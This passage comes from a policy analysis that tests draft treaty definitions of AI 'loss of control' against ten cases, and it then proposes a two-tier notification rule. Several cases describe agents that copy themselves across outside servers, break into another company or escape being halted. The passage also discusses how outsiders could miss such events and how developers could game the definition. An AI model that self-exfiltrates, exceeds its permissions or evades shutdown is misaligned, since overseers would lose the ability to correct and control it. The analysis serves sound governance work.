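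In Case 9, the combined clause improves on *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the Safety Report. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, which a government could dispute when the copies have done nothing yet. Under the Safety Report's wording, a government could claim that a criminal might be in control, or that recovery was slow but not extremely costly. The combined clause leaves less room for either argument because it requires only a failed attempt to halt the copies, a date, and the model's earlier test results.

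On case 10, the power grid, the combined clause does worse than the Safety Report's definition. That definition seems to fit, since regaining control would take either three years or a deadly blackout, but a footnote limits the section to active rather than passive loss of control. Gruetzemacher adopts the same definition but counts over-dependence on AI as an "accidental" loss of control, so the two sources classify the grid differently. The combined clause clearly excludes the grid, which is wrong by the reference classification. Condition (c) is not met because the switch became unusable after the operator let its engineers go, not because of anything the controllers did.

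These counts depend heavily on which cases are on the list. Adding five more power-grid cases would make the EU Code look best, and adding five more cases of chatbots that broke a rule would make it look worse. A wording that covered nothing would have three misses and no false alarms. There is good evidence for counting case 5 as a loss of control, which would give the combined clause and the Safety Report one more miss each. The combined clause also has an unfair advantage over the other four wordings, because only it was written with these ten cases in view. A proper test would use cases that someone else chose after the wording was fixed.

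### Removing one element at a time

| Element removed | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|
| (a) AI system | None of the ten |
| (b) Nobody can halt it | Cases 5 and 6 come in, wrongly |
| (c) Own actions, not authorised | Case 10 comes in, rightly; case 7 becomes arguable |
| (d) Severity | None of the ten |

Without (b), almost any unauthorised act by a model with strong hacking skills would count as a loss of control, even if its operator could stop it at once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents would both qualify.

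The clause scores better on the ten cases without (c), with no misses and only one arguable false alarm, the stolen model in case 7, where a lawyer could deny that the thieves have "lawful authority". The reasons for keeping (c) come from outside those cases. Suppose a hospital's AI system adjusts hundreds of ventilators, and the engineers who look after it understand it well and can correct it. The system meets (b), because halting it suddenly would kill patients, and (d), because it runs an essential service. Without (c), the treaty would class this well-run hospital as having lost control. It would also treat a gang's use of an AI agent to attack banks as a loss of control, since nobody with lawful authority could halt the agent.

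Removing either (a) or (d) alone doesn't change the result for any listed case, because the Morris worm fails both and the other cases that should be excluded fail (b) or (c). That is a weakness of the list of cases, and negotiators should not conclude that they could drop either element. Without (a), the clause would cover the NotPetya malware. Without (d), it would cover a weak model that kept copying itself between badly secured home computers and did little else. If both were removed, it would be arguable whether the clause covered the Morris worm, since clearing it took a few days.

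### One hour, 72 hours or 30 days

The time limit in (b) runs from when somebody with authority first tries to halt the system. Changing the limit affects three cases. The last column of the table gives the average time in which hosting companies would have to find and delete each copy for the expected number of copies to fall to one by the deadline. It applies the growth model used earlier for recoverability, with 100 copies whose number doubles every two days.

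| Time limit | Case 5 | Case 8 | Case 9 | Time to delete each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Arguable | Caught | Caught | 13 minutes |
| 72 hours | Not caught | Caught | Caught | 13 hours |
| 30 days | Not caught | Arguable for the first month | Caught, but a month late | 2 days |

With a one-hour limit, OpenAI would have to show that all of its roughly 1,200 agents would have stopped in that time after an order. It might well be able to, but the published accounts do not settle whether it could. Hosting companies could hardly ever delete copies within 13 minutes, so nearly any escape by a capable agent to several outside servers would count as a loss of control, even if the hosts deleted the copies the next day.

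A 30-day limit, by contrast, is too long. The government in case 8 could claim for a month that its engineers were about to regain control of the cyber agent, and nobody could prove otherwise while copies of it spread through foreign hospitals.

Of the three, 72 hours seems best for a definition with serious consequences. It is still a compromise, because an agent can do a lot in three days, and Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A shorter limit would be better for warning other states, if the warning commits nobody to drastic action.

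### Failures that remain

A developer could still authorise everything its agent does. The rule on permissions prevents it from doing this with a sentence in the terms of service, but it could have an AI system write 10,000 separate permissions, each naming particular actions and computers, and get an employee to sign them. Those permissions would count as long as the employee could withdraw them. Nobody would know whether she could until she tried, and a developer content with everything its agent does would have no reason to ask her to try.

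A state could also claim that it can halt a system but prefers not to. If copies of its agent turned up in a neighbour's ports and the claim was true, this would be an attack and (b) would not be met. If the claim was false, it would be a loss of control. The neighbour could not tell whether the claim was true. A government that makes this claim while the copies are doing damage is in effect accepting responsibility for them, but it risks almost nothing by making the claim while they are idle. The treaty could require the state to demonstrate its control by halting some copies that its neighbours have picked, and treat it as unable to halt the system if it does not. A government that had released the agent in secret would probably refuse.

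The facts that decide (b) and (c) are mostly in the developer's own records. *Signals in the Noise* lists 12 traces that outsiders might observe. One of the most valuable, an agent making unexpected connections or copying itself across computers, is hard to observe unless regulators have access to company data. The paper concludes that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It also predicts that outsiders will see less as more agents run on their owners' own machines. Applying (b) and (c) would therefore depend on developers reporting themselves honestly, since a dishonest developer would be judged on whatever it chose to release.

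Loss through dependence remains outside the clause because of (c). There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. This is much less serious than a country being unable to run its grid, but it shows that the loss can be measured. The same report describes "reliance drills", which organisations could use to check whether staff depend on AI too much. A treaty could require them for essential services alongside the shutdown drills, as a duty independent of the definition.

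### A version with two tiers

Several of these problems arise because one definition has to support both a telephone call and an emergency. A version with two tiers might read:

> Tier one. A Party shall notify the other Parties within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system able to cause harm above [the threshold]:
>
> (i) has, without specific permission, reached computers outside the limits set for it, or changed the means of stopping or monitoring it; or
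>
> (ii) could not be halted within [one hour] by anyone with lawful authority, whoever permitted its actions, without causing harm above [the threshold].
>
> Tier two. No Party shall knowingly permit conduct likely to bring about a loss of control as defined in (a) to (d). The Parties may take the emergency measures in [the annex] only if an independent body finds that a loss of control exists and that harm above [the threshold] has begun or is imminent.

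The verdicts in the last column concern the emergency measures.

| Case | Tier one: notify | Tier two: emergency measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Not caught | Not caught |
| 5. Hugging Face break-in | Caught | Not caught |
| 6. Misconfigured tests | Arguable | Not caught |
| 7. Stolen weights | Arguable | Not caught |
| 8. State cyber agent | Caught | Caught |
| 9. Copies on rented servers | Caught | Not caught until harm is imminent |
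| 10. Dependent power grid | Caught | Not caught |

The clearest improvement is in case 5, which should lead to a notification without counting as a loss of control. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" does not require anyone to know whose agent is involved. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had been in different countries, Hugging Face's government could have called three days before OpenAI began stopping its test runs.

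Case 9 also becomes safer to include, because a mistake about copies that a criminal was directing would not by itself allow emergency measures. The developer that authorises everything has to be reported under (ii) once there are grounds to suspect that nobody could halt its system, because (ii) applies regardless of who gave permission.

Tier one also covers the power grid. A 24-hour deadline would not suit that case, but the treaty could set different deadlines for different events, as the EU does. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. The company has ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The treaty could allow several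 months for reporting dependence. The EU's periods start only when a company learns that its model was involved, so a treaty that copied them exactly would not have led OpenAI to give an earlier warning in case 5.

The combined definition hardly repairs two of the failures. A state can still claim that it could halt its system, and the developer still holds most of the evidence, although a lower standard of proof makes it easier for victims to report a loss of control.

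The broad trigger would also produce many calls about incidents that turn out to be minor. If one in 20 of the 698 incidents from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had met tier one, governments would have made about 35 calls in six months, or nearly six a month. One in 20 is a guess and may be far too high, since most of the systems involved could not have caused damage on the required scale. The estimate of calls could also be too low, because there were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, and public conversations leave out anything that happens inside an AI company. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition, people could cry wolf.

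Governments could limit the damage from a mistaken tier-one call by keeping the response mild. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches. The second includes shutting down networks and cutting off computing power. The most drastic includes shutting down power supplies, even if the result is catastrophic, to prevent something worse. Tier one should lead only to the mildest class, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and the annex for tier two could also allow the second. Governments would be unwise to authorise the most drastic class in advance on the basis of any definition.

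He would also choose measures according to whether an AI system is deliberately undermining human control or the loss is accidental. The distinction makes sense for planning, because a system that is deliberately undermining control, unlike an accidental fault, adapts to what people do. But early in an incident nobody may know which it is, so a treaty should not make the duty to notify depend on it.

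*Signals in the Noise* also mentions a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A finer scale would let governments match their response to an incident more closely. But it would also give them five boundaries to dispute, instead of only the two that trigger the duty to notify and the emergency measures.

Governments are likely to mind disclosure most. Rivals would have learned from a prompt call about case 5 that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of breaking into another company, and perhaps how the model got past that company's defences. Under the EU rules, a company has to identify the model and the chain of events in its initial report. The first call under a treaty could cover much less, such as where the agent has been seen, how to recognise it and how to block it. In the European Commission's text, reporting an incident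 is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a treaty should copy that.

Domestic law would have to change as well. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and allows officials to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The federal government would therefore have to decide what to send abroad, and 24 hours is not long for that. Developers usually have 15 days to report, which could delay the warning further.

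Each government would also need an office that can judge such a call at any hour. Uuk and colleagues note that the mandate of South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on other risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A warning from Seoul about an agent that had merely copied itself might therefore reach people in Washington who work mainly on other risks.
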